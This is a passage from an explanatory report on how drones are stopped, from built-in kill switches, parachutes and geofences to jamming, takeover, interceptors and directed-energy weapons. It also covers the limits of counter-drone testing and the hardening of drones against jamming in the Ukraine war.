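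Matternet afterwards removed the sharp edges, added a second cord and fitted a louder siren. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board also wanted the drone to try to end the flight in a controlled way before it deployed its parachute. PX4 takes this graded approach, which might have saved the drone in the January case. It might not have helped in May, since a drone that is already swinging out of control may be unable to land.

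### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024 the company Sky Elements flew 500 drones, each weighing about 1 kg, in a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Soon after take-off several collided and fell, and one flew into the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

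The problems began during a hurried preparation, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. About five drones did not accept their data. The crew got all 500 onto the network about five minutes before the show, then restarted the fleet and removed two drones. But nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly and crossed each other's paths as they moved into their first formation.

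The NTSB completed its investigation in September 2026 and named the pilot's failure to position the show correctly as the probable cause. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reported that the pilot had placed the centre of the show about 5 m from where it should have been and turned the whole show by about 7 degrees. A turn of that size moves a point 100 m from the centre by about 12 m. Together the errors brought the show about 18 m closer to the spectators.

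The show had a geofence, a boundary stored in software that is supposed to keep drones away from people. The mistaken rotation that misplaced the drones also put the fence too close to the audience. The pilot's laptop still had an old 5 m buffer for the fence, which reduced the safety area further. The company had changed its standard to 1 m twelve days earlier.

After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones and let the show continue. Pausing it would have taken several steps, and the drones would still have had to land from the middle of their flight paths. The pilot judged this more dangerous than continuing, and the rest of the fleet finished the show and landed without further trouble. Continuing can be the least bad response to a fault when hundreds of machines have to move together and no one has prepared a safe way to interrupt them, although it is usually the worst.

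Sky Elements proposed more time on site before shows, extra training for pilots and a second person to verify every step. These measures are reasonable given the cause, but they don't change the drones, so the fence still depends on people entering the right position.

### Staying inside the area, or falling gently

Regulators have two main ways to protect people on the ground from a drone that fails. They can require the operator to fly it only where it can't hit anyone, or they can limit how hard it could hit someone.

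European rules use the first approach for riskier flights and give credit for the second. Operators in the EU's "specific" category have to assess the risk of the flight and show that their precautions match it. They commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. The Swiss regulator was applying version 2.0 under the EU rules in May 2023. The more dangerous the flight would be without precautions, the stronger the evidence the operator has to provide.

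PX4 has built SORA's division of airspace into its software. The drone has an inner area in which it is meant to fly. If it leaves that area, it carries out a mild response such as holding or returning. If it also crosses an outer boundary, it carries out an emergency response, typically ending the flight. The gap between the boundaries has to be wide enough for the drone to stop, which for a drone with rotors takes at least

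stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A drone flying at 25 m/s needs 62.5 m to stop, assuming it decelerates at 5 m/s². If it fails to stop and cuts its motors at the outer boundary from a height of 120 m, it may land 124 m beyond that boundary. The nearest bystander would then have to be more than 186 m from the edge of the planned flying area, before any allowance for wind, delays or errors in position. The distance is far smaller for a slow drone at a height of 20 m, so operators in tight spaces have good reason to fly low and slowly.

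All this depends on the drone having an accurate position. A fence can't contain a drone that has a false position, and in Orlando the fence was in the wrong place. Limiting the force of the impact helps even when either position is wrong.

In January 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a rule on flying small drones over people. Under the rule, a drone must not be able to injure someone more severely than a rigid object that transfers a set amount of energy. That amount is 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) for drones that can fly over people fairly freely and 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules) for those with more restrictions. A drone that crumples on impact can therefore carry more energy than the limit and still pass.

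These limits are strict. A 1 kg drone like those in Orlando gains 15 joules by falling about 1.5 m. After about 8 m it reaches 80 joules, an older threshold for fatal injury that many authorities still use. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board traces the 80-joule figure to military wound research from around the First World War, which is a rather weak basis for judging how badly a drone will injure a child.

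Heavier drones need parachutes. The standards body ASTM has had a standard for their design, manufacture and testing, F3322, since September 2018. The parachute must work after enough motors have failed to bring the drone down. It needs an automatic trigger, and the standard also calls for a manual one. The lines must not tangle, wear through or catch on sharp edges as the parachute opens, and the drone must then descend at the specified rate. It must also carry warning labels for emergency crews.

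The standard already existed when the Zurich cord snapped, and its provision on sharp edges describes that failure almost exactly. The Swiss regulator required compliance with the standard before flights could resume, and an independent party checked the evidence.

But F3322 leaves the permitted impact energy to each country's aviation authority, and when it came out most had not set a limit. A parachute can pass every test in the standard and still deliver a dangerous blow. The fully loaded Matternet drone weighed 13.2 kg and came down at up to 5 m/s, which gives

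½ × 13.2 × 5² = 165 joules

or about twice the 80-joule threshold. Flying without cargo helps more than one might expect. Speed under a given parachute rises with the square root of the weight, so the energy rises with the square of the weight, and the empty drone would have landed with about 118 joules.

Without a parachute, the same empty drone falling from 100 m would hit the ground with about 11,000 joules, so the parachute removes nearly 99% of the energy when it works. But the parachute would have to slow the loaded drone to about 3.5 m/s to keep the impact below 80 joules, and to about 1.5 m/s to keep it below 15 joules. The investigators recommended that the Swiss regulator make sure a drone under its parachute could not seriously injure anyone. Matternet's list of changes, which is not exhaustive, does not include a slower descent.

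## Stopping a drone from outside

Police can't press the kill switch on someone else's drone, and they rarely know which fail-safe response its operator chose. They can interfere with the signals it uses, or catch, damage or destroy it. INTERPOL (2022), reporting on an exercise at Oslo airport, calls a countermeasure "cooperative" if it relies on the drone behaving as designed and "non-cooperative" if it physically forces the result. By that definition, jamming is cooperative even against a hostile pilot, because the result depends on how the drone's software responds.

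### Jamming and takeover

Jamming the command link triggers a drone's fail-safe behaviour rather than stopping the drone. The drone then returns home, hovers, lands or carries on, depending on what its operator set. INTERPOL warned that drones did not follow these routines reliably, and that a drone without one would crash or fly away.

A jammer can therefore work as intended and still make things worse. Suppose police jam a drone over a full stadium. If it returns home, the crowd is safe and officers may be able to follow it to the pilot, but the pilot may also get it back and try again. If it lands where it is, it comes down among the spectators. If it hovers, it stays overhead until the jamming ends or the battery runs low. The police usually can't tell beforehand which it will do.

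Jamming also doesn't work on drones that fly without a radio link. In June 2023 the US Army and its contractors spent four weeks in Arizona testing defences against drones that follow a stored route to a target and need no operator after launch. The U.S. Army's *Army, joint force work to counter evolving small unmanned aircraft threat* quotes the official in charge, Colonel Michael Parent, as saying that such drones are harder to counter. Jamming doesn't affect drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable either. Hezbollah used these against Israeli troops in early 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel, US test 20 systems for shooting down advanced drone threats*, Hezbollah's first-person-view drones killed or wounded more Israeli soldiers that year than several hundred Iranian ballistic missiles did, because Israel had prepared better for the missiles.

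Even against an ordinary radio-controlled drone, a jammer has to drown out the pilot's signal at the drone. A jammer that works in an open field may fail when the drone is far away or behind a building.

Jamming satellite navigation stops the drone from using satellite signals to find its position, but leaves the pilot's command link working. A pilot with a good camera view may still be able to fly by hand. A drone following a stored route may drift, land or continue on its other sensors. If police jam both navigation and the command link, they may also prevent the drone from returning home.

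Nobody can be sure where a drone will end up if it can't determine its position. In a 2025 trial in Alaska for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, one company's drone repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and finally crashed into a hill, and another company's flew past its target (C4ISRNet, *Jammed and confused*, 2025; republished by UAS Vision). *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones repeatedly strayed into Latvia in May 2026, apparently because Russian jamming had diverted them. If jamming was the cause, it protected the drones' targets in Russia by moving the danger to a country that wasn't in the war.

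Spoofing can give a defender more influence over a drone than jamming, because the drone steers by the position it calculates from false signals. But the defender still has to guess how the drone will respond, and other receivers nearby may pick up the same signals.

Taking over control solves part of this problem. The defender's system sends commands that the drone accepts as its pilot's, and can then direct it to land at a chosen place. When takeover works, it is probably the gentlest form of interdiction, since the drone stays intact and under someone's control until it lands. It requires a drone that receives radio commands, and a system that can identify the model and imitate its controller. Takeover is therefore most likely to fail against a home-made drone, a new model or one whose maker has secured the link well. A failed attempt may at least be harmless, because the drone stays under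 its pilot's control.

### Nets, interceptor drones and guns

Physical methods don't depend on the drone's settings, but they require the defender to hit it. A net tangles the rotors. If the net stays attached to an interceptor drone, the interceptor may be able to carry the captured drone away; otherwise it falls.

*Pentagon exploring counter-drone systems to prevent incursions over national security facilities* (Redd, 2025) describes a demonstration of twenty systems in Florida, where an interceptor caught a mock hostile drone in a net. Capture requires the interceptor to get very close to a target slow enough to catch. When capture fails, it is usually because the interceptor misses.

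Other interceptor drones ram the target or explode beside it. On 26 May 2026, several European companies demonstrated theirs to NATO officers at the Sēlija range in central Latvia. An interceptor from the Latvian company Eraser failed on its first attempt but succeeded in a later demonstration. Nordic Air Defence's Kreuger 100 hit its first and third targets but missed its second. Origin Robotics' Blaze found, approached and hit a target by itself, though an operator decided whether to set off the warhead.

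That makes four hits in the six attempts that Ruitenberg describes in detail, and six attempts are far too few to rank the products. Two hits in three attempts, for example, are consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 9% to 99% at the 95% confidence level. The demonstrations show that a modern interceptor can miss in a planned test, with its maker's staff present and a target supplied by a local company.

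Major Modris Kairišs, who heads Latvia's Autonomous Systems Competence Center, said at the range that defenders have to succeed every time, whereas an attacker needs only one drone to get through. The arithmetic is hard on defenders. If they stop each drone with the same probability, and failures are independent, the chance that they stop every drone in a group is:

| Chance of stopping each drone | One drone | 10 drones | 50 drones |
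|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Defenders can improve these chances by trying again if they have the time and enough interceptors for every target. But an interceptor that misses is another drone in the air that has to come down safely.

An interceptor also has to be fast enough to reach its target. Russia has begun to use jet-powered attack drones, and Ukraine was testing four possible interceptors for them in August 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests Four Interceptors to Counter Jet-Powered Geran Drones* (2026).

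Guns and missiles damage the aircraft until it can no longer fly. It may fall whole or in pieces, and if it was armed, its warhead may still be live. The shooter needs a clear view and somewhere safe for both the drone and any stray shots to land, which rules out most shooting in a city. When guns fail, it is usually because they miss a small, quick target. Missiles are more accurate, but defenders can run out of money or missiles. Ruitenberg cites an estimate from Ali Javaheri of the research firm PitchBook that defenders were using interceptors costing $1 million to $12 million against attack drones costing $15,000 to $50,000. At those prices, an interceptor costs 20 to 800 times as much as the drone. Javaheri suggested that investors look for defences costing less than $30,000 per engagement.

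Cheap interceptor drones are the main answer so far. Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council says the country made 100,000 of them in 2025. They help less outside a war, where the harm from one falling drone may matter more than the interceptor's price. Andy Myers, who managed counter-drone tests for the US Department of Homeland Security, said that military systems are often "not going to be appropriate for us to use domestically", according to a department summary relayed by C-UAS Hub.

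### Lasers and microwaves

A high-energy laser heats the drone until a part fails, and the drone then usually falls. The operator has to keep the beam on a small moving target, and cloud, rain or an obstacle can block the beam. A high-power microwave weapon disrupts or damages the drone's electronics. It can affect several drones at once, which makes it attractive against swarms, but it may also affect other electronics.

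The military has spent years developing these weapons because it expects them to provide cheaper shots than missiles, and more of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *El Paso Shutdown Puts Focus on Army’s Struggle to Counter Drones* (2026). The article is about a laser whose use led to an airspace closure in Texas.

Directed-energy weapons have worked in trials. Defense Daily's *In Recent DoD Counter-Drone Demo With HPM Systems* reports that three companies brought microwave systems to a demonstration in Arizona and had varying degrees of success. Matt Ross, the director of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said in August 2026 that "we've proven that the science works" for both kinds. He told Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military to host directed energy ‘shoot-off’ amid governmentwide counter-drone push*, that the remaining task was to learn how to use them on a working base without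 disrupting it.

The task force is therefore running a year-long pilot programme at five US bases, where ordinary service members operate and maintain the weapons instead of the manufacturers' staff. It wants to find out how much power the systems use, how often they break and what they cost, so that commanders can compare them with conventional interceptors. In October the Pentagon named the first four systems for the programme (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*).

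A more direct comparison should follow in mid-December 2026. The Pentagon chose seven companies from 13 applicants to fire lasers at target drones at Dugway Proving Ground, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Invites Seven Industry Teams to Directed Energy Shoot-Off at Dugway* (2026). The companies will face planned scenarios and have a strong reason to do well in them, because Ross wants good performance to lead immediately to an order. The base programme may reveal more about how the weapons hold up after the test.

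### Tests at airports

In 2018, Congress told the FAA to test equipment for detecting drones and for stopping them, which the agency calls mitigation. The resulting test programme, the largest made public, took place at five US airports. *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process* (Lyons and Patterson, 2024) reports that the FAA flew 42 drones on 14,772 flights at Atlantic City, Syracuse, Huntsville, Rickenbacker and Seattle. Eighteen companies supplied 21 detection and nine mitigation technologies. The mitigation tests covered only radio takeover and radio interruption, so they provide no evidence about nets, guns or lasers.

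Thirteen of the detection technologies (62%) and three of the mitigation technologies (33%) completed the programme. These completion rates do not measure how often the equipment worked, since a mitigation system could finish the programme despite missing many drones, or stop every drone and still have to leave because of its effect on the airport's radio environment. Lyons and Patterson give radio-frequency problems and performance as the main reasons for dropping out, but do not say how many companies left for each. Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* reported that the agency was still analysing how well the equipment had performed.

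The gap between 62% and 33% is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the 16 technologies that finished had been picked at random from the 30, they would have included three or fewer of the nine mitigation technologies about 15% of the time. The percentages leave out seven more companies that withdrew before signing contracts, for reasons such as the war in Ukraine and supply problems.

INTERPOL's exercise at Oslo airport was much smaller, but its report gives the result of every jamming trial. Over three days in September 2021, INTERPOL and its Norwegian partners assessed 17 counter-drone systems in 61 tests while the airport stayed open. Most tests concerned detection. On the last day, seven suppliers brought nine jammers.

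Each supplier chose the drone's starting distance and then jammed the drone for a few seconds. If the pilot still had control, the drone moved closer for another attempt. Seven of the nine jammers eventually took control away from the pilot. One never did, and the organisers disqualified another because it jammed GPS, which many airport systems use to keep time.

A jammer counted as successful if the drone began its own emergency return. The trial therefore tested the jammer and the drone's fail-safe together, on a new, unmodified drone set to fly home. The result doesn't show how the same jammers would have done against a drone with a different setting. Each jammer was also tested only once, so a success proves little about its reliability, as with the Airspeeder's pre-flight check.

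None of the seven successful jammers worked at the distance its supplier had first chosen. This suggests that the suppliers couldn't predict very well how their equipment would perform at a real airport. It doesn't prove that they had exaggerated, because the rules let them start far out without penalty. INTERPOL noted that companies do most of their testing in open places unlike the sites they hope to protect, and that many suppliers at Oslo needed more than the nine hours allowed for setup.

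These results are more than five years old, and INTERPOL described them as historical and not necessarily a reliable guide to future performance. They are still a useful example of a test with stated criteria for success.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has run newer tests with airports in mind. In April 2026, its staff spent five days trying detection and mitigation systems against several types of drone, and the FAA section that hosted them collected performance data (Jia, *TSA Counter Drone Testing*). In July, the TSA evaluated more systems at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where FAA staff watched and recorded the radio emissions of each mitigation system (Healey, 2026, *TSA cUAS Testing Support*). Those recordings could help show whether a system would interfere with aircraft, which matters as much to an airport as whether it stops drones. Neither source gives results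 from the tests.

### Tests for police and border agencies

The Department of Homeland Security has run a separate series each year since 2023. In the first round, at Camp Grafton in North Dakota, it studied how physical methods of stopping drones affect their surroundings when they work. This was a sensible place to start, since a police force may have to reject an effective weapon because of where the debris would land. In a statement carried by Unmanned Airspace, the department said only that the initial observations had given it a "basic understanding" of these effects.

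In a later three-week round at the same camp, ten companies demonstrated satellite navigation jamming, munitions fired from handheld weapons, directed energy and drones that attack other drones. Customs officers and the Secret Service watched. The department said the results would shape future tests, including some in which a team plays the attacker, but it published no success rates.

The newest round ran from 3 to 13 November 2026 at a test site of the Choctaw Nation in Oklahoma. According to Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Counter-Drone Tech at Choctaw Nation Testbed in Oklahoma* (2026), experts judged 11 companies' systems on effectiveness, reliability, set-up time, ease of deployment and collateral effects, among other things. These criteria are much more useful to a police buyer than a hit count alone. But the announcement gave no scores, so a police chief can't tell from it which kind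 of system did well.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Testers can report different success rates for the same test because they don't all define success the same way. Suppose a jammer faces 100 drones on their way to a power station and breaks the link to 90 of them. Of those 90, 60 return home, 15 land at once, 10 hover until their batteries run low and then land, and 5 continue on a stored route. A tester who counts broken links will report 90%, one who counts drones kept away from the power station will report 85%, and one who counts drones that landed at once will report 15%.

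Companies publish the most flattering count. In December 2026 the American company X-Bow announced "three successful test flights" of an interceptor on social media, according to Fox and Lion's *X-Bow's Buckler interceptor completes three test flights* (2026). "Successful" may mean only that the missile flew as planned. The announcement, as reported, did not include the number of drones hit.

Official figures can be just as hard to use. DVIDS's *USNORTHCOM counter-small UAS fly-away kit attains operational certification* reports that a military team spent several days at a US bomber base in October 2025 "successfully engaging more than 100 targets of interest". That would be an excellent result if the team faced 105 targets but a poor one if it faced 400, and "engaging" a target doesn't necessarily mean stopping it.

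Tests usually use cooperative targets. At Oslo, police pilots flew unmodified drones from well-known makers on agreed routes, and the suppliers' own trained staff operated the equipment. INTERPOL pointed out that modified drones might have produced different results, and that in real use the operator would probably be a police officer or someone who works at the site. Everyone in such a test also knows when to expect the drone. These conditions tend to make the scores better than they would be in routine use, when the guard may be tired.

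Test results are also sometimes kept secret. In June 2024 the US military tested nine systems in Arizona against more than 40 drones at a time. Parent called it "a very successful demonstration", according to U.S. Army's *Joint Counter-Small UAS Office conducts successful counter drone-swarm demonstration*, but said he couldn't discuss the actual results, as Army Times' *DOD event challenges industry to down largest drone swarms to date* reported. Armed forces have a good reason for secrecy, because an enemy would like to know which defences fail, but it prevents outsiders from checking claims of success. Israel and the United States announced in November 2026 that they had tested about 20 systems together, without saying how any of them performed.

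Jamming is the most common method of stopping a drone from outside, but it is especially hard to test and so has some of the least test evidence. It can disrupt aircraft navigation and mobile phones, so the US military can test it only in very particular circumstances. Even some major recent exercises left it out and mostly tested cheaper ways of shooting drones down, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon replicated a Ukrainian-style drone attack in Florida* (2026).

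Many tests also don't compare the new equipment with anything else. Stopping 80% of target drones is a poor result for an expensive system if a soldier with a shotgun can stop 85% of them. In November 2026, *The Army turns to an old standby to take down drones* (Terrill, 2026) reported that US soldiers had tested shotguns as a control group for newer technology. Testers in an early Arizona trial were also fairly careful about their data. According to the U.S. Army, they recorded how many rounds each gun fired per engagement and what damage the target took, which makes it possible to tell whether a gun was effective or its results were due to luck.

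The Pentagon's branches ran 67 counter-drone tests between September and December 2025. Ross said the tests were well-intentioned, but that his task force couldn't see all the data in a way that allowed "informed comparisons" between systems tested in different places.

In March 2026 the task force issued guidelines for uniform, repeatable testing. ExecutiveGov's *JIATF-401 Adopts Standard Testing Guidelines for Counter-Drone Tech* reports that every evaluation of a system for countering small drones must now record the same core performance data. The task force wanted to keep results from ending up in "disparate silos of unknown provenance and inconsistent quality", according to a summary quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon counter-drone task force issues guidance on testing, federal surveillance laws*. It also hoped to avoid duplicate tests and show companies which capabilities to work on.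 It first released only the summary, but the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria to Inform Future Demonstrations* later announced the release of the full unclassified version.

Common records should help the Pentagon compare tests, but they will help outsiders much less, because publishing the criteria doesn't oblige anyone to publish the scores. They also won't make up for tests that use easy targets. Ross said that for the most promising technologies, the task force had looked at performance data from Ukraine instead of the department's own tests. In Ukraine the drones are real and their operators are trying to get them past the defenses, but nobody can arrange for two competing systems to face the same attack.

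## Drones made to withstand jamming

Early in the war in Ukraine, Russian and Ukrainian drones needed radio or satellite signals, and jamming stopped many of them. Both countries then turned to hardening, which means changing a machine so that it keeps working under jamming or attack. By late 2026, jammers had no effect on a large share of the small drones at the front, and apparently less effect than before on many long-range ones.

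### How jamming spread and how the drones changed

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a NATO-supported study for the French institute Ifri, traces the contest between drones and jammers. In 2022 Ukrainian units used cheap commercial drones to find Russian columns, and Russia sent truck-mounted jammers against the drones. During 2023 jammers became small enough for a soldier to carry.

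Jamming worked very well for a while. According to *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, jamming and air defences together kept both sides from influencing the fighting with air attacks just behind the front for about three years. Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen (2026), in *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo*, report that jamming constantly brought drones down, and that one operator's unit lost 15 reconnaissance drones in a day. They interviewed 28 soldiers, officials and others in Kyiv in autumn 2025 but did not visit the front. Tenenbaum also co-wrote the Ifri study, so it and *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* aren't independent accounts.

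Developers responded to jamming in three ways. They connected drones to their pilots by cable, which removes the need for a radio link. They made radio links more resistant, so the links can work despite some interference. They also added more onboard guidance, so drones can navigate without satellites and complete the last part of an attack without the pilot's commands. Sweijs and colleagues call jamming the main reason for developing AI-enabled drones.

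Fiber-optic cable made the clearest difference. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army's research centre, dates the first documented Russian cable drone to March 2024. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, says Russia first used them in large numbers that August, against Ukrainian troops who had crossed into its Kursk region. Those troops depended on a single supply route and withdrew in March 2025. Sutea relies partly on strike videos from Russian bloggers, who probably left out most of the misses.

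Ukraine had experimented with cable drones since 2022 but struggled to produce enough of them. According to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026), they made up 70% of the drones the National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* says they make up 60% of Russia's small attack drones in certain key sectors. That figure comes from Frontelligence Insight, a Ukrainian analysis group campaigning for tighter sanctions on Russia's suppliers. The share along the whole front may well be lower.

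A jammer becomes much less useful as more drones use cables, even if it works as well as before against radio-controlled ones. Suppose it stops 80% of radio-controlled drones and no cable drones. If 20% of the drones it faces use cables, it stops 64% of the total. If 70% do, it stops only 24%.

### What the loss figures can show

Long-range drones fly too far to trail a cable, so jamming remained more effective against them. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports a late 2024 comparison by the Institute for the Study of War that makes jamming look extremely effective. EW stands for electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. Most of the drones were Shaheds, an Iranian-designed type that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target.

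The 45% comes from a single night, and Ukraine's Air Force did the counting:

| Attack | Launched | Shot down | "Lost" to electronic warfare | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 78 (74%) | 23 (22%) | 4 (4%) |
| 1–2 December 2024 | 110 | 52 (47%) | 50 (45%) | 8 (7%) |

The share lost to jamming doubled, but the share neither shot down nor lost rose slightly. On these two nights, at least, jamming seems to have stopped drones that gunners and missile crews would otherwise have shot down. The December count also includes decoys, which Russia sends to exhaust the air defences, so a "lost" drone would not necessarily have hit anything. "Lost" means only that the drone didn't reach its target, and some of these drones flew on into Russia or Belarus.

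*December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026), published by the Institute for Science and International Security, another Washington research group, covers a whole year. The share of launched drones that hit something rose from 3.4% in January 2025 to 17.3% in December. With decoys excluded, it rose from an estimated 6% to 29%. Anokhin attributes the increase partly to better resistance to jamming, live video that lets operators correct a drone's course, and targets closer to the front.

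These figures can't show that jamming has declined, because Anokhin's table counts every drone that did not hit as an interception, whether a missile destroyed it or a jammer sent it astray. The hit rate could be 17% even if jamming still stopped 45% of the drones. The hit rate also depends heavily on the choice of targets. On some days with 100 to 200 drones, 40 to 50% of them hit, whereas on 26–27 December only 4.8% of 519 did. Russia could have raised its average considerably just by attacking places nearer the front.

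Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports an estimate by RUSI, a British defence institute, for Ukraine's own drones, but it also covers all defences together. The Ukrainian military's data on the guided rockets it received from the West are more useful here. Nearly 70% of them hit their targets in 2022, but often only about 8% did in 2025. Russian air defences had improved, and electronic warfare plays a significant part against weapons like these, which steer partly by satellite and so still need an outside signal.

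### Kyiv on 2 December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones, killing nine people and injuring 47, according to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said two jamming systems were protecting the capital, one against satellite navigation and one against radio control. The drones instead used their onboard systems to find targets, and struck more or less at random.

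*Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, published by the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, explains that drones with autonomous guidance do not depend on the signals that the jammers block. The fail-safe routine in these drones was meant to complete the attack, whereas a delivery drone's is meant to land it safely.

Beskrestnov's account is plausible, but he inferred it from where the drones came down. Several hit the historic centre, near the opera house and the German embassy, and a deliberate attack on that district could also explain this. He pointed out that Ukraine has to import effective missiles, so he had a reason to stress what jammers can't do. If he is right, the attack went beyond the practice Kostiuk and colleagues described in February 2026, in which human operators kept control over lethal decisions.

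### A stop that nobody designed

Jamming stops a drone by cutting off an outside signal it needs, so it doesn't work on a drone that can fly without that signal. Russia and Ukraine removed the need deliberately to resist jamming, but a company could do so for unrelated reasons. For example, a delivery company might add camera navigation to make its flights safer between tall buildings, where satellite reception is often poor. Its drones would then keep flying if police jammed satellite navigation around a stadium.

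The ability of police to stop a drone by jamming it is easy to lose because nobody designed it as a safety feature. A kill switch appears in the design documents, and someone is responsible for testing it, but a safety review of a new model could easily miss that jamming no longer works.

The war is strong evidence that removing a machine's dependence on an outside signal also removes a way to stop it. Both armies were trying to defeat jamming, so the war is not evidence that designers do this unintentionally. The claim that they do rests on the fact that engineers normally treat dependence on a weak outside signal as a defect and fix it when they can.

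A machine can also depend on a company's service. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service, which Russian forces had used to control some of their attack drones. ISW judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supplies at longer distances, and reported that Russia was looking for alternatives. According to Euromaidan Press, the block sped up Russia's switch to radio networks that are harder to jam.

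The block worked quickly and affected thousands of terminals, but it also gave Russia a strong reason to make sure that nobody could do the same thing again. Once a defender has used a stop like this, it may not work again. This is a reason to save it for occasions that matter, though that is hard to do in a war, when every day seems important.

Ukraine has the same weakness. In October 2026, Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* reported that restrictions on US satellite services had exposed Ukraine's reliance on American technology. Kostiuk and colleagues recommend combining several satellite and ground networks so that an army can keep fighting if one provider fails. This is sensible for an army, but it also means that no single provider could switch off the army's machines.

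### What still stops a hardened drone

Drones hardened against jamming still have many limits, and a net or a bullet can still stop them. Molloy, who interviewed 38 people from Ukraine and Australia, reports that a cable adds weight and can catch on trees. Russian cable drones had to slow down in the woods of Kursk, where Ukrainian soldiers shot some of them down with shotguns. Every drone eventually runs out of battery or fuel, and one that steers by camera may do badly in fog.

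Most of these limits eventually end a flight, but they don't let a defender choose when. The drones over Kyiv would have run out of fuel at some point, but that didn't protect the people below. A limited range protects only people who live beyond it, and both sides have steadily extended the range of their cable drones. Physical vulnerability is the only limit on the list that a defender can exploit at a chosen moment.

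Ukraine has used interceptor drones very successfully. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that by May 2026 they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types. Molloy puts the interception rate for Shahed-type drones that month at 92%. Russian launches then fell noticeably.

Russia responded by making its drones faster. It launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and Harasym and colleagues found that the share of drones Ukraine intercepted began to fall. Ukraine's interception rate has since partly recovered. On 6 December its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces were shooting down 80% of the jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He called the other 20% "a bloody awful situation". If both rates are right, a jet-powered drone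 is about two and a half times as likely to get through as an ordinary one was in May.

Interceptors now stop some of the drones that jamming can't. But a jammer can affect every drone in its area that needs the signal, for as long as it has power, while an interceptor stops one drone at most. Defenders therefore have to stop hardened drones one at a time, which favours whoever can send more drones.

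Jamming still has some use. For *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) visited a Ukrainian jamming unit whose commander showed them maps of Russian flight paths. Drones began to avoid the area after the unit set up its equipment. The unit chose which maps to show, but a detour uses up some of a drone's range even if nobody shoots it down. Thomas Withington, an analyst at RUSI, told them that "any advantage you get is temporary". Kostiuk and colleagues call the effectiveness of electronic warfare "contested", which fits the evidence better than the claim in their summary that the cable drone made the jamming race obsolete.

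### Hijackers, police and civilian machines

The owner of a civilian drone has good reasons to want it hardened. The commander of the jamming unit said that for a time his soldiers could bring Russian drones down by a form of takeover. A criminal could use the same kind of weakness to steal a delivery drone or fly it into something. The police could use it to land a drone that its owner is flying over a crowd. Both would be imitating the owner, so if the manufacturer fixes the weakness, both lose that way of taking control.

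Whether hardening helps depends on who controls the machine and who wants it stopped:

| Situation | Effect of hardening |
|---|---|
| The owner wants to stop the drone during jamming | Helps if it protects the command link |
| A hijacker tries to take control by radio | Helps, because the attempt is more likely to fail |
| The owner misuses the drone | Hurts, because police lose a way to stop it |
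| A hijacker already has control, for example with a stolen password | Hurts, because it now protects the hijacker |
| Faulty software ignores the owner's commands | Hurts, because outsiders can't easily interfere |

Whether hardening drones against jamming does more good than harm depends largely on how often an outsider could have used jamming to stop one. Suppose that hardening would prevent 10 hijackings a year in some country, and that owners there misuse drones 1,000 times a year. If police with a jammer are on hand in 5% of those cases, and jamming ends half of them safely, hardening prevents 25 successful stops. A hijacking would have to be at least two and a half times as harmful as an ordinary misuse for hardening to be worthwhile. If police are on hand in only 1% of cases, only five stops are lost, and hardening is worthwhile even if the two are equally harmful. These numbers are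 invented, but losing the ability to jam drones probably matters a lot around stadiums and airports and very little over farmland, where nobody has a jammer. Unfortunately, the same model of drone may fly in both places.

Another argument for hardening drones against jamming is that the most dangerous users may already be able to avoid it. Sutea writes that Mexican cartels and Sudanese militias are reportedly adopting cable drones. If so, leaving ordinary drones open to jamming mainly helps stop people who aren't trying very hard to avoid being stopped. But those people probably cause most of the unwanted flights that police deal with, so being able to jam their drones is still useful.

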